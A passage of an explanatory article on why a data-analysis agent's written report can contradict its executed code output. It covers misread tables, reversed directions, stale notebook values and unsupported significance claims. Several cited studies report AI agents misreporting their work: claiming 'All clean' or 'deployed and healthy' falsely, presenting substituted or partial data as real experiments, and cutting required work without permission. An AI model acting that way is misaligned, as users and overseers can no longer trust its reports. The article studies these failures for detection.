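# When a language model's written report disagrees with the output of the code it ran

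## What counts as a mismatch between a report and the code that ran?

An analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code on data over several steps and then reports its findings in prose. For example, a person uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question. The agent loads and cleans the data, fits a model or draws a chart, and writes a few paragraphs that include numbers. Many readers read only those paragraphs. But the numbers in them come from a different process than the numbers the code produced. Nothing in the usual design of these systems forces the two to match, and they often disagree. The agent can swap two averages, describe a fall as a rise, include a figure from an abandoned run, or give a margin of error that no code calculated.

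### From code to prose

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, a paper on statistical testing with such agents, describe the cycle. From the text so far, which is its context, the model predicts how likely each possible next token is, draws one according to those odds, adds it to the context and starts again. A model on its own can therefore write code but cannot run it. A separate program, the harness, does the running, and an analysis goes roughly like this:

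1. The harness puts the user's question, the names of the data files and a description of the available tools into the model's context.
2. The model writes some code, token by token, inside a request to run it.
3. The harness passes the code to an interpreter, usually Python's, which executes it on the actual data. The model generates nothing in the meantime.
4. Whatever the code printed goes back into the context as text, along with any error message. A plot may come back as an image.
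5. The model carries on from this longer context, either with more code or with its final answer.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a documentation page for the Claude models, included a short, complete example of a model running code and reporting the result. Someone asks for the mean and standard deviation of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The model writes six lines of Python, which print a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.8722813232690143. The model then reports the mean as 5.5 and the standard deviation as "approximately 2.87".

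Python computed 2.8722813232690143 and would print the same digits if someone ran the script again. The model produced 2.87 by sampling tokens, as it does all its text. The long decimal was in its context, which presumably made "2.87" by far the most likely thing to write next but did not guarantee it. No program copied the stored value into the sentence or compared the sentence with the output before the user received it. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that because the model samples tokens at random, the same context can lead to different outputs. A model could therefore, in principle, report the same table correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next.

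Google's *Code execution*, the equivalent page for the Gemini models, labels the parts of a response along the same line: the model generates the text and the code, and the execution result comes from running the code. A more formal description of the process leaves the same gap. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, write the work of a data-analysis agent as a function,

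f(D, Q, T) → (S, R),

where D is the data, Q the question, T the set of tools, S the sequence of intermediate states and R the final report. The function has no term that makes R agree with S. If the two agree, it is because the model happened to write R that way.

The model also writes only from what has reached its context. If a script saves a table to disk and prints nothing, the model does not receive the figures. The newer version of Anthropic's *Code execution tool* mentions a small case of this, in which the developer's application receives a list of the files a command has saved, but Claude does not.

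The executed output is everything the code produced when it ran (printed text, tables, logs, saved files, plots). The execution record is the saved commands, outputs and files of a run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of programming agents, explains that a report can be checked against this record because the agent writes its plan and closing report, while the surrounding software logs each action as it happens. The separation is imperfect because the agent also writes the code, which can print a typed-in number as easily as a computed one.

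### One output and five false sentences

Take an invented experiment with two groups, in which each participant ends up with a score. The agent's first script compares the groups and prints a difference of −0.61. The file turns out to contain duplicate rows, so the agent writes a second script that removes them, and this one prints:

```
control:  n=120  mean=4.62  sd=1.85
treated:  n=118  mean=4.18  sd=1.81
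difference (treated - control): -0.44   p = 0.065
```

The standard deviation (sd) measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The p-value of 0.065 means that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 6.5% of such experiments. Researchers usually call a result significant only when p is below 0.05.

A good report of this output might read, "Treated participants scored 0.44 points lower than controls on average (4.18 against 4.62), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065)." This sentence contains several claims, where a claim is one checkable statement, such as a number together with the quantity it is supposed to measure. The claims are the two means, which group each mean belongs to, the size of the difference, its direction, the p-value, and whether the difference is significant. Any of these can be wrong even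 if the others are right.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable rule for deciding which claims are faithful, meaning in agreement with the executed output. The paper studied agents that write software, but the rule also applies to those that analyse data. A claim is faithful if the record supports it in its full scope, under the conditions it names and for the state of the work it describes. It is unfaithful if the record contradicts it, or if it asserts something identifiable that goes beyond what the record establishes. If the relevant evidence is missing, the claim stays unresolved.

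Each sentence below fails that rule.

| Sentence in the report | What the record holds | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Controls averaged 4.18 and treated participants 4.62." | 4.62 for controls, 4.18 for treated | Each mean belongs to the other group |
| "Treatment raised the score by 0.44." | A difference of −0.44 | Right size, wrong direction |
| "Treatment lowered the score by 0.61." | −0.44 in the final run, −0.61 before the duplicates came out | The figure comes from an earlier state of the data |
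| "Treatment led to a significant fall in the score." | p = 0.065 | The word claims more than the test supports |
| "The score fell by 0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.07)." | No interval of any kind | No code computed the interval |

A single wrong verb, such as "raised," can reverse a finding even when the report copies every digit correctly. This can happen because the output marks a decrease with a minus sign, while the report expresses it with a verb.

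The 0.61 sentence reports a stale result, an output from an earlier state of the code or data that the report presents as current. An earlier run did compute that number, so it would be faithful to write "before we removed duplicate rows, the difference was −0.61." Whether "significant" is accurate also depends on context, in this case the threshold. A p-value of 0.065 would have been significant if the researchers had set a threshold of 0.10 in advance.

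The confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, is probably the hardest of the five for a reader to catch, because it is centred on the right estimate and has a believable width. But it excludes zero, which a 95% interval from the same test cannot do when p is 0.065. The standard calculation from the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes gives roughly −0.91 to 0.03.

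### Three labels for a reported number

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled individual numbers in papers by research agents, which also design the experiments. Their scheme separates faults that look alike in the text.

A number is traceable if the record shows it, allowing for rounding, as the value of the exact quantity the sentence names. One paper gave a particular entropy as 0.8749 bits, and a result file held 0.87487 under that entropy's name. A misattributed number appears in the outputs but belongs to another experiment, metric, group or run. Another claim in the sample gave 0.1000 as the result for one encoder, a component of a machine-learning model. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the entry whose context best fitted the sentence was a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number came from the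 wrong source.

A number has no source if it appears nowhere in the available outputs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that this does not prove the model invented the number, since the code may have computed it without saving it. Other evidence sometimes settles the question. For example, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found a report that gave an energy of about 596 picojoules, while the report's own data file held 1191.4. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also exclude numbers that describe a choice rather than a result, such as a significance threshold of 0.05.

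In the two-group example, the swapped means and the 0.61 are misattributed, and the interval has no source. The labels don't apply to "a significant fall" because it contains no number to trace.

Real agents make these kinds of errors outside data analysis too. Yang and colleagues describe one that reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10, the original six and four new ones. Another agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that the service was deployed and healthy. The health check had passed, but it had run on the older version, so the agent attributed a real result to the wrong version.

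A number in a report can be faithful to the output even if the code never printed it. Suppose the report on the two groups describes "a 9.5% fall". The code never printed 9.5, but 0.44 / 4.62 = 0.095, so the figure follows from two values it did print. Reports often include figures derived this way. An example answer in Zhu and colleagues, about predicted and actual electoral votes, includes the subtraction in the sentence, 364 − 349 = 15. Derived figures are faithful if their inputs are traceable and suit the claim, and the arithmetic is right. Dividing by the treated mean instead gives 0.44 / 4.18, or 10.5%, which is not the fall from the control group's level. The printed values are also rounded, so the exact percentage could be anywhere from about 9.4 to 9.6.

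### Faithful reports of wrong code

A faithful claim can still be false, because the code may have computed the wrong thing. Faithful and unfaithful reports both occur with correct code and with incorrect code.

If the script removes the duplicates and prints −0.44, the code is right. A report that treatment lowered the score by 0.44 points (p = 0.065) is faithful to that output, but a report that treatment raised the score by 0.44 points is not.

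Suppose nobody notices the duplicates, and −0.61 is the only difference the agent ever computes. "Treatment lowered the score by 0.61" is then a faithful report of the output of wrong code. It matches the output exactly but misstates what happened to the participants. The same sentence was unfaithful in the table above because a later run had replaced −0.61 with −0.44. Judging whether a sentence is faithful therefore requires checking it against the record of what ran.

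A report can misstate the output of faulty code and still be true. Suppose a script swaps the labels of the two groups and prints a difference of +0.44, but the model writes, contrary to that output, that treatment lowered the score by 0.44. The two errors cancel, and treated participants did score lower, but the report is still unfaithful because the model had no result that supported it.

Even Anthropic's ten-number example has a mild form of this problem. Its script divides by the number of values, which is right when the ten numbers are the whole population. For a sample, statisticians usually divide by one less, which gives 3.03. "Approximately 2.87" is faithful to the output in both cases, but whether it is correct depends on which standard deviation the person wanted.

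Alfaqeeh and colleagues also caution that when their labels mark a claim as supported by the recorded files, the experiment may still be unsound. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can accurately report that it left a task unfinished, or misreport a task it completed.

A report can also describe working code accurately and still mislead because of how the analysis was chosen. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that could test the effect of a minimum wage on teenagers or on adults, and that picks teenagers because their estimated response is larger. Even if the agent runs that test correctly and describes it accurately, the p-value is generally not valid, because the agent used the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. Comparing the report with the test's output would show no mismatch.

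## How does a correctly computed number become wrong in the prose?

Even when the code is right and its output reaches the model's context, the number in the report can be wrong, because the model has to find it among the other printed values and then restate it in a sentence. Swapping the two group means in the earlier example is a reading error. Writing that treatment "raised" the score by 0.44 is a restating error, because the model had the right number but chose the wrong verb.

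### Reading a printed table

An analysis agent gets many of its results as printed tables. The invented example below uses the layout that pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, gives to grouped results. It compares a proposed model with a baseline on validation (val) and test data.

```
                 mean    std
model    split
baseline val    0.912  0.045
         test   0.887  0.051
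proposed val    0.921  0.026
         test   0.894  0.044
```

A person reads the table by looking down the "mean" column and across the row, but a language model receives it as one string, in which a line break is just another token. The last line contains "test", 0.894 and 0.044, but not "proposed", which pandas printed only once, on the line above, or "mean", which is five lines up. To report the proposed model's test score, the language model has to take the label "proposed" from the previous line and match the first number with the first heading.

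Finding the right value is easy in a table with four rows, but real output may have forty columns, or several tables with the same headings printed one after another for different runs. Neighbouring values often differ only in the third decimal, so a number copied from the row above or below looks as plausible as the right one.

Printing a table can also leave out data. By default, pandas shortens a table of more than 60 rows to the first five and the last five, with a row of dots between them, and it drops the middle columns of a table that is too wide for the line. A model that then writes "the largest value was 0.93" has found only the largest value in the ten rows it received. The full table is still in memory, so the model could have found the true maximum with one more command.

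Sometimes the agent itself shortens the output. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for formatting and other faults, and kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary line alongside a list of problems, which the filter would have removed. Of the 339 unfaithful claims the study classified, 21 (6.2%) were misreported check outcomes of this general kind.

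Wrong quantities were rarer, at 11 of the 339. One was the list of pending tasks that supposedly grew from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10 files. Adding the four new files to a total that already included them would give 14, but the case description doesn't establish that the agent did this. The wrong count was also in a project status file, so any later agent that relied on that file would have started from 14. The agent corrected the file only after the user asked how the list had suddenly grown.

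### Right digits, wrong quantity

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced the unsupported numbers in papers by research agents and found that most were misattributed, in recurring patterns. Copying the wrong digits may therefore not be the main problem.

| What the paper reported | Where the value occurred in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453, from a different run |
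| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline run |
| A mean error over three seeds | The result of a single seed, or the absolute error where the paper gave a relative one |
| An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | The error of a different arm, which used a learned encoder |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the extra quantum operations a method needs | A timer line: one step took 1.57 seconds |

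(Fidelity measures how close a quantum state comes to its target, with 1 as a perfect match. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so one seed means one run.)

The 0.045 is the wrong statistic and comes from the wrong run. Such a slip could easily happen, because programs often save a mean and a standard deviation under names that differ only in the last few letters, and an error of 0.045 is as believable as one of 0.026. Reporting the baseline's fidelity as the proposed method's probably does more harm, because the comparison between those two is usually the point of the paper.

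The timer example needs more caution. A research agent's files can hold thousands of numbers, and nearly any short number will turn up among them by chance. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took reported values and shifted each by seven units in its last decimal place. Although the shifted values were wrong by construction, 88% still matched some entry in the files. So the paper's 1.57 may not have come from the 1.57 seconds in the log. The agent could have worked the figure out in a step it never saved, or made it up. The baseline's fidelity is stronger evidence of a mix-up, because the matching entry is the same kind of quantity as the one reported in the sentence.

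Long files can't be the whole explanation either. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 received one claim at a time, with the three entries that best matched it and a written guide to the labels. It still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers as traceable. The model was checking claims rather than writing them, but both tasks require comparing the label in a file with the words in a sentence.

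In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested specifically for this type of error. They asked three agents 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The numbers came from the filings, not from code the agents had run, so the results show how well agents read and label printed figures and are only indirect evidence about data-analysis reports.

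The test gives each reported number separate verdicts on its value and its binding. The value check asks whether the digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is right. The binding check asks whether the number refers to what the sentence says it does, which the test breaks down into five parts:

- the entity, such as a company (in a data analysis, perhaps a group or a model)
- the concept, such as current debt (the metric or statistic)
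- the period (the date, or the run)
- the unit
- the scope, such as one firm or a whole group of firms (one seed, or the average of all of them)

A number that passes the value check and fails the binding check is a "right number, wrong account" error. If V is 1 when number i passes the value check and 0 otherwise, B does the same for the binding check, and N is how many numbers the test could score, then the error rate is

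(1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ).

Each term equals 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong, so the sum counts exactly those cases.

GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two were held by Point72, a group of investment firms. It answered 256. That figure was in the filing, but it was the holding of one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's current debt as 4,892, which was only the long-term debt due within one year. Current debt was 4,955. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reported a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter filing as the fiscal year-end figure.

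| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed the binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| The same errors, as a share of all numbers that failed any check | 82% | 77% | 68% |

All three agents rarely miscopied a number. They did worst on questions about a group's combined holding, where fewer than half of their numbers passed the binding check. In half of the wrong-account errors on those questions (86 of 172), they gave a single firm's holding as the group's total. Reporting one seed's result as the mean of three also substitutes a part for the whole.

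The shares in the last row depend on a broad definition. Zhu and colleagues also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a wrong-account error, though it is arguably just a wrong answer. Without those cases the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%. Some of the errors probably came from missing information rather than misreading. For example, an agent that receives only one firm's row probably can't report the group total. The agents had to search for the relevant passages, and in a separate trial a similar search found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions.

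The test also hints that table layout matters. For most tables, the software that prepared the filings wrote each number right next to its row label and column heading, so the heading was never far away. On the financial-statement and executive-pay questions, which mostly drew on tables in that form, between 92% and 100% of the numbers passed the binding check. The share-holding reports came as one row per line, without a unit, and only 65% to 83% of the numbers passed on those questions. But the share-holding questions were also harder in other ways, and the search step missed more of what some of them needed. The study didn't vary a table's layout or size while keeping the question the same, so it can't show how much either one matters.

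### Rounding, percentages and units

A model that has found the right number still has to write it down, and it rarely writes every digit. If the output holds a value u and the report gives it as v, with d decimal places, the reported value is faithful when

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues apply this rule, with a tiny allowance for the way computers store decimals. A model may report 0.87487 as 0.8749, because the gap of 0.00003 is under the limit of 0.00005, but not as 0.8748, where the gap is 0.00007. The limit is wider with fewer decimals, so 0.87 is also faithful.

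Rounding twice can make a correct number wrong. If the code computes 0.3546 and prints 0.355, the model may write 0.36. That is an acceptable rounding of the printed number, but the computed value rounds to 0.35. Rounding can also move a number across a threshold. A p-value of 0.0503 can be reported as "p = 0.05", but "p < 0.05" is false, so a comparison with a threshold has to use the unrounded value.

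Percentages add another step, because code often stores a share as a fraction and a report usually gives it as a percentage. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore compare a reported percentage v with both the stored value u and 100u, so that 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804. But this check also accepts "0.0804%", which is a hundred times too small if the stored 0.0804 is a fraction. Only the column name or the code can show whether the file stores fractions or percentages.

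A change between two percentages is even easier to get wrong. If an error rate falls from 20% to 15%, it has fallen by 5 percentage points, or 25 percent. A script that subtracts the two rates prints −0.05. If the model reports this as "the error rate fell by 5%", it changes the claim, because a 5% fall from 20% would leave the rate at 19%. Some readers will guess that the model meant percentage points, but they can't confirm it from the sentence alone.

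A model can get units wrong in a similar way. One of the filings in the NumTrace test had a table of deferred pay in dollars, but Claude Opus 5.5 read the column as thousands of dollars and reported a balance of $542 as "$0.54 million". The test's value check deliberately ignores factors of a thousand, so the number passed that check but failed on the unit. In a data analysis, a model could make the same kind of mistake by reporting milliseconds as seconds, or a coefficient per year as one per month.

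### Reversed directions

Describing a signed difference with a verb such as "rose" or "fell" requires the order of the subtraction as well as the sign. The two-group output showed the order beside the number, as "treated - control". If the script had printed only "difference: -0.44", the model would have had to check its own code to determine which group scored lower. Words such as "improved" also depend on whether a high score is good, which may not be in the output. Ratios of rates have no minus sign even when they show a reduction, as when the treated rate divided by the control rate is 0.8.

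In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models misstate the direction of a result they already have. They used records of published clinical trials. Each record named the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, quoted the passage with the numbers, and labelled the outcome as significantly increased or decreased. Under each of several set-ups, two models each wrote two short reports on each of 30 records, for a total of 120 reports per set-up. A reviewer who didn't know which set-up had produced a report judged whether it kept the direction, reversed it or left it unclear.

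| Set-up | Reports with a clear direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing from the record | 117 | 14 (12.0%) |
| The same, with instructions to be faithful | 112 | 10 (8.9%) |
| A fixed structure for the report | 116 | 13 (11.2%) |
| Evidence in labelled blocks that the report had to rely on | 108 | 6 (5.6%) |
| A second pass to check and revise the draft | 109 | 11 (10.1%) |
| A template that software filled with values the model had picked | 119 | 17 (14.3%) |

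In a further set-up, claim-locked reporting, software fixed the direction of each claim before the model wrote anything, and no report reversed it. The other six set-ups can't be ranked with confidence, since each rate rests on between 6 and 17 reports. Overall, roughly one report in ten stated the opposite of a result that the model had in front of it, which is striking for such a short task. With the template, software wrote out the chosen values exactly, but this did not make the stated direction more reliable, because the model still chose what went into the template.

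A report can reverse a result even when every number in it is correct. In one of the trials, about how the body processes a drug, the result was a decrease, but a model reported an increase using values from the record. FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into single facts and checks whether the source supports each one, gave the report a perfect score of 1.00. In the NumTrace test, Zhu and colleagues found 350 statements of change that passed the value check and gave a direction in words. Twenty of them (5.7%) contradicted the sign of the reference value.

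Fan and colleagues also looked for wrong numbers in a larger set of 800 reports per set-up. An automatic check raised 213 flags for free writing. The researchers read them and attributed most to harmless mismatches or errors in the check, but 47 were statistical results missing from the record, equal to 5.9% of the reports. The template had 20, or 2.5%. The check couldn't distinguish a badly miscopied number from an invented one, because neither appears in the record. It also accepted any number within 5% of a recorded value, so it would have missed 0.46 written in place of 0.44. On these figures, free writing reversed a direction about twice as often as it gave an unsupported result, although the two rates come from samples of different sizes.

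Both measurements started from published evidence that someone had already organised into a record. An analysis agent has to find the result in its own output first, which could raise its error rate. But a printed "-0.44" may be easier to follow than a passage from a medical article. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

### "Significant", "robust" and "no effect"

Some words in a report express a judgment about the numbers. "Significant" is the clearest example, because anyone can check it against the p-value and the threshold, as with the "significant fall" in the two-group example.

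Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, tested how often an agent's verdict goes beyond its own statistics. VERITAS is a system in which several agents plan an analysis of medical scans, write the code and interpret the results. The researchers compared it with simpler set-ups on 64 hypotheses about heart and brain-tumour scans, and ran each set-up ten times per hypothesis. A run that completed all its steps ended in a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive. With VERITAS itself, 87.5% of runs got that far with frontier models and 78.1% with smaller open-weight models. Separately, a fixed rule gave each run a label based on its statistical output, and the agents never received that label:

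- Supported: p is below 0.05 and the effect goes in the predicted direction.
- Refuted: p is below 0.05 but the effect goes the other way, or p is 0.05 or more in a study with at least 80% power.
- Underpowered: p is 0.05 or more and the power is below 80%.
- Invalid: the data can't answer the question, or the code failed.

Power is the chance that the test would come out significant if the true effect were the smallest size anyone cares about.

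An overclaim is a verdict of yes on a run whose label was not "supported". Hallucinated significance is narrower and covers only yes verdicts on runs that reported a p-value of 0.05 or more, or no p-value.

| Set-up | Overclaim, frontier models | Hallucinated significance, frontier models | Overclaim, open-weight models | Hallucinated significance, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script, with measurements prepared in advance | 34.7% | 11.7% | 44.7% | 10.9% |
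| One script that also had to extract the measurements | 45.4% | 11.0% | 65.1% | 8.7% |
| Up to three rounds of code and output | 14.8% | 0.0% | 25.6% | 1.5% |
| One model guided through planning, coding and interpretation | 13.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| VERITAS | 20.0% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 2.7% |

The single-script set-ups did by far the worst. Stoffl and colleagues credit self-correction for the improvement further down the table. But the better set-ups also had a separate step in which the model interpreted the output after the code ran, and that step could be responsible too. That explanation would fit the idea that models misjudge significance less often when they have to look at the result before they answer.

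However, the percentages include errors other than misreading. A run with no p-value counts as hallucinated significance even if there was nothing to misread, and an overclaim can follow from code that failed. Each rate is also calculated over a different set of runs, so subtracting one column from another would be meaningless. The frontier set-ups mainly used GPT-5.2, which is older than the models in the NumTrace test.

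When p is high, reports often include the sentence "the treatment had no effect." The p-value alone can't support that claim, because p can be high whether the hypothesis is refuted or the experiment is underpowered. For the invented experiment with p = 0.065, whether the claim is justified depends on the smallest difference worth knowing about. If that is half a point, the power was only about 55%, and the result leaves the question open. If it is a full point, the power was about 99%, and the experiment is good evidence against an effect that large. The power was 38% for one of the brain-tumour hypotheses, which compared 13 patients with 86 others.

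Other verdict words have no fixed definition, so errors are harder to count. In a second part of their study, Fan and colleagues had models write longer reports on brain-imaging results and counted the sentences that used words such as "robust", "causal" or "conclusive" without a hedge. Freely written reports averaged 2.95 such sentences each. Because the count only looks for particular words, it misses overstatements phrased in other ways and can flag harmless sentences.

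A correct number can mislead when the report leaves out the conditions under which it was computed. In the same imaging data, the analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only 8 when it also adjusted for body mass index, the measure used to define the two groups. A report that gave only the first number and called it an effect of belonging to the obese group would match the output but omit the result that undercuts its claim.

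A verdict can also be right with no valid result behind it. On the five hardest hypotheses in the VERITAS study, which needed statistical models with several variables, some single-model set-ups gave the correct verdict in up to 92% of runs, but none of those set-ups produced statistics that led to the correct label. Stoffl and colleagues interpret these verdicts as correct guesses. All five hypotheses were true according to the reference analysis, so a language model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

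## How do earlier, failed or discarded runs distort a report?

An analysis agent may run dozens of commands in one session and produce several values for the same quantity, such as one from before a bug fix, one from a quick test on a small sample, and one from the final run. All are real outputs, but the older ones are out of date, like the difference of −0.61 computed before the duplicates were removed.

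### A notebook that keeps an old figure

Many agents work in a notebook, a document made up of blocks of code, or cells. A program called the kernel runs the cells one at a time and keeps every variable in memory until someone restarts it. In this invented example, an agent analyses waiting times at a clinic. The numbers in brackets show the order in which the cells ran.

```
[1]  df = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")
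[2]  adults = df[df.age > 18]
[3]  mean_wait = adults.wait.mean()
[4]  print(len(adults), round(mean_wait, 1))
     412 37.6
```

The agent notices that the filter leaves out 18-year-olds. It corrects that cell, runs it again, and adds a new cell for the summary:

```
[5]  adults = df[df.age >= 18]
[6]  print(f"{len(adults)} adults, mean wait {mean_wait:.1f} minutes")
     431 adults, mean wait 37.6 minutes
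```

The corrected cell replaced the table of adults, but the agent never reran the cell that computes the mean. The printed line therefore combines the new count with the old mean. If the 19 extra patients waited 22 minutes on average, the correct mean is (412 × 37.6 + 19 × 22) / 431 = 36.9. Python doesn't update `mean_wait` when the table changes, as a spreadsheet would, because `mean_wait` is a number in memory with no link to the table it came from.

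A report that "the 431 adults waited 37.6 minutes on average" would match the last output exactly, but the only computation of 37.6 used 412 patients. The claim would therefore fail the rule from Yang and colleagues that a claim needs support for the state of the work it describes. A reader could discover the mismatch by checking the order in which the cells ran, or by restarting the kernel and running everything from the top.

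If the agent deletes a notebook cell, the variables it created stay in memory, so later cells can use a value that no visible code produces. Running a cell twice can also cause errors. If a cell converts minutes to hours by dividing a column by 60, and the agent runs it twice, the values end up 60 times too small. The saved notebook shows the cell only once, so the code looks correct.

### Old files and lost outputs

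A script that starts from scratch each time has no leftover variables, but it can still read files left by earlier runs. Suppose a script saves its results to `results.csv` as its last step, and a revised version crashes halfway through. The old file remains, and the next command can build a summary table from it without any error. The risk probably grows when an agent returns to the same folder many times. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on writing follow-ups to scientific papers, and restarted each agent up to five times in the same workspace, which still held the files from its earlier sessions.

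An old value can also remain in the model's context after a correction. In long sessions, many harnesses save room by cutting older outputs or replacing them with a summary. The summary might include "mean wait 37.6 minutes" but omit the filter used to calculate it. If the agent then corrects the filter, nothing in its context marks the figure as out of date. If the harness keeps every output instead, the context contains two values with the same label, and the model might report the earlier one.

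Nobody seems to have measured how often each of these routes puts a wrong number into a data report. The clearest documented cases come from software work. Yang and colleagues found that 12 of their 339 unfaithful claims credited real work or results to the wrong version of something. In the "deployed and healthy" case, later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. Another agent wrote a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes). The project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code.

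In both cases a name stayed the same while what it referred to changed. "Production" could mean the old process or the new one, just as `adults` first meant 412 patients and then 431.

An agent can also avoid the problem. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents on long AI research tasks, includes notes from a session in which an agent fine-tuned a language model and measured progress with IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The original model scored 0.4732 on all 541 prompts. A quick evaluation on 50 samples then gave 0.52, but the standard error was 0.07, so the apparent gain of about 0.05 was well within the noise. On the full test, the fine-tuned versions did worse than the original. The agent had also saved each of its 15 experiments as a separate version, with the change, the reason for it and the score, so it could match each score to the code that produced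 it.

### Failed runs with normal-looking results

A run can fail and still print a number. The usual cause is a fallback, a piece of code that supplies a substitute value when something goes wrong:

```
try:
    accuracy = evaluate(model, test_data)
except Exception:
    accuracy = 0.5
print("accuracy:", accuracy)
```

If the test file is missing, the evaluation fails, the second branch sets the accuracy to 0.5, and the script prints "accuracy: 0.5" with no error message. Programmers write code like this so that one failure doesn't stop a long job. But the model may read the output much later and report that the classifier did no better than chance. That report matches the printed output. Only the code shows that 0.5 may be a placeholder, and it doesn't show which branch ran.

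Code can also fail without any substitute value. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. But the routine meant to create them skipped any block of commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so it created nothing and the user got the same errors after a restart. Another agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin still hung when the user tried it.

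In data analysis, the data itself can be the stand-in. The best evidence comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, in which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither agent could have seen in training, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%.

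In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.48% once. In these four runs, and in a fifth that scored 80.30%, the system had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes omitted this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and mentioned neither in its papers. In one of the two, according to the log, the agent created new data to make training or prototyping faster. That is reasonable for a trial run, but the agent reported the trial as the real experiment.

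### Reports that describe the plan

A report's description of the method can be out of date even when its results are current. Suppose a settings file specifies ten random seeds, but one of the ten runs crashes, so the log has only nine results. If the model takes the number of seeds from the settings and the average from the results, it will write "mean over ten seeds" next to a correct mean over nine. It can also misreport training length if it copies a maximum number of passes through the data that the run never reached.

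Lee and colleagues found mismatches between paper and code in 90 of the 135 papers their agents submitted, and false claims of completed work in 68. An LLM judge flagged these problems by comparing each paper with its code and logs, so the counts depend on the judge's accuracy.

One of the agents, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four kernel families (types of mathematical function) at two settings, 6 and 7, but its launch script included those families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and gave it the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program printed "41/41" because all the experiments on that list had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. In later reviews, the agent kept relying on this count as evidence that the plan was complete.

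Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the agents' sessions by hand. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller, such as fewer experiments, without permission. Changing a plan is normal in research and does not harm the report if the report describes the change.

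Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports by programming agents drift towards the original plan. They turned each plan P, action log L and report R into a sequence of basic action types, such as reading, writing and running code. Then they measured how much of the report fits inside each of the other two:

C(R, X) = (length of the longest sequence that R and X share, in order) / (length of R)

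Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads it and then makes two edits without running the tests. Its report describes reading, editing and testing. All three steps fit the plan, so C(R, P) = 1, but only two fit the log, so C(R, L) = 2/3. Rep is therefore 1/3, and a positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

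Across 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, but they increasingly did as the work departed from the plan. The measure records only the type of each action, so a report that mentions one test would still match a log in which the agent ran a different one. It therefore can't show that any particular sentence is false, but the pattern fits the idea that models fill in a report from what they meant to do.

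### The best of several runs

A report can also mislead by giving a current, correct number from a real run and leaving out the other runs. Suppose an agent tries k versions of a method that are all equally good, and each measured score is the true value μ plus random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be

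μ + c σ, with c ≈ 1.16 for k = 5, 1.54 for k = 10 and 1.87 for k = 20.

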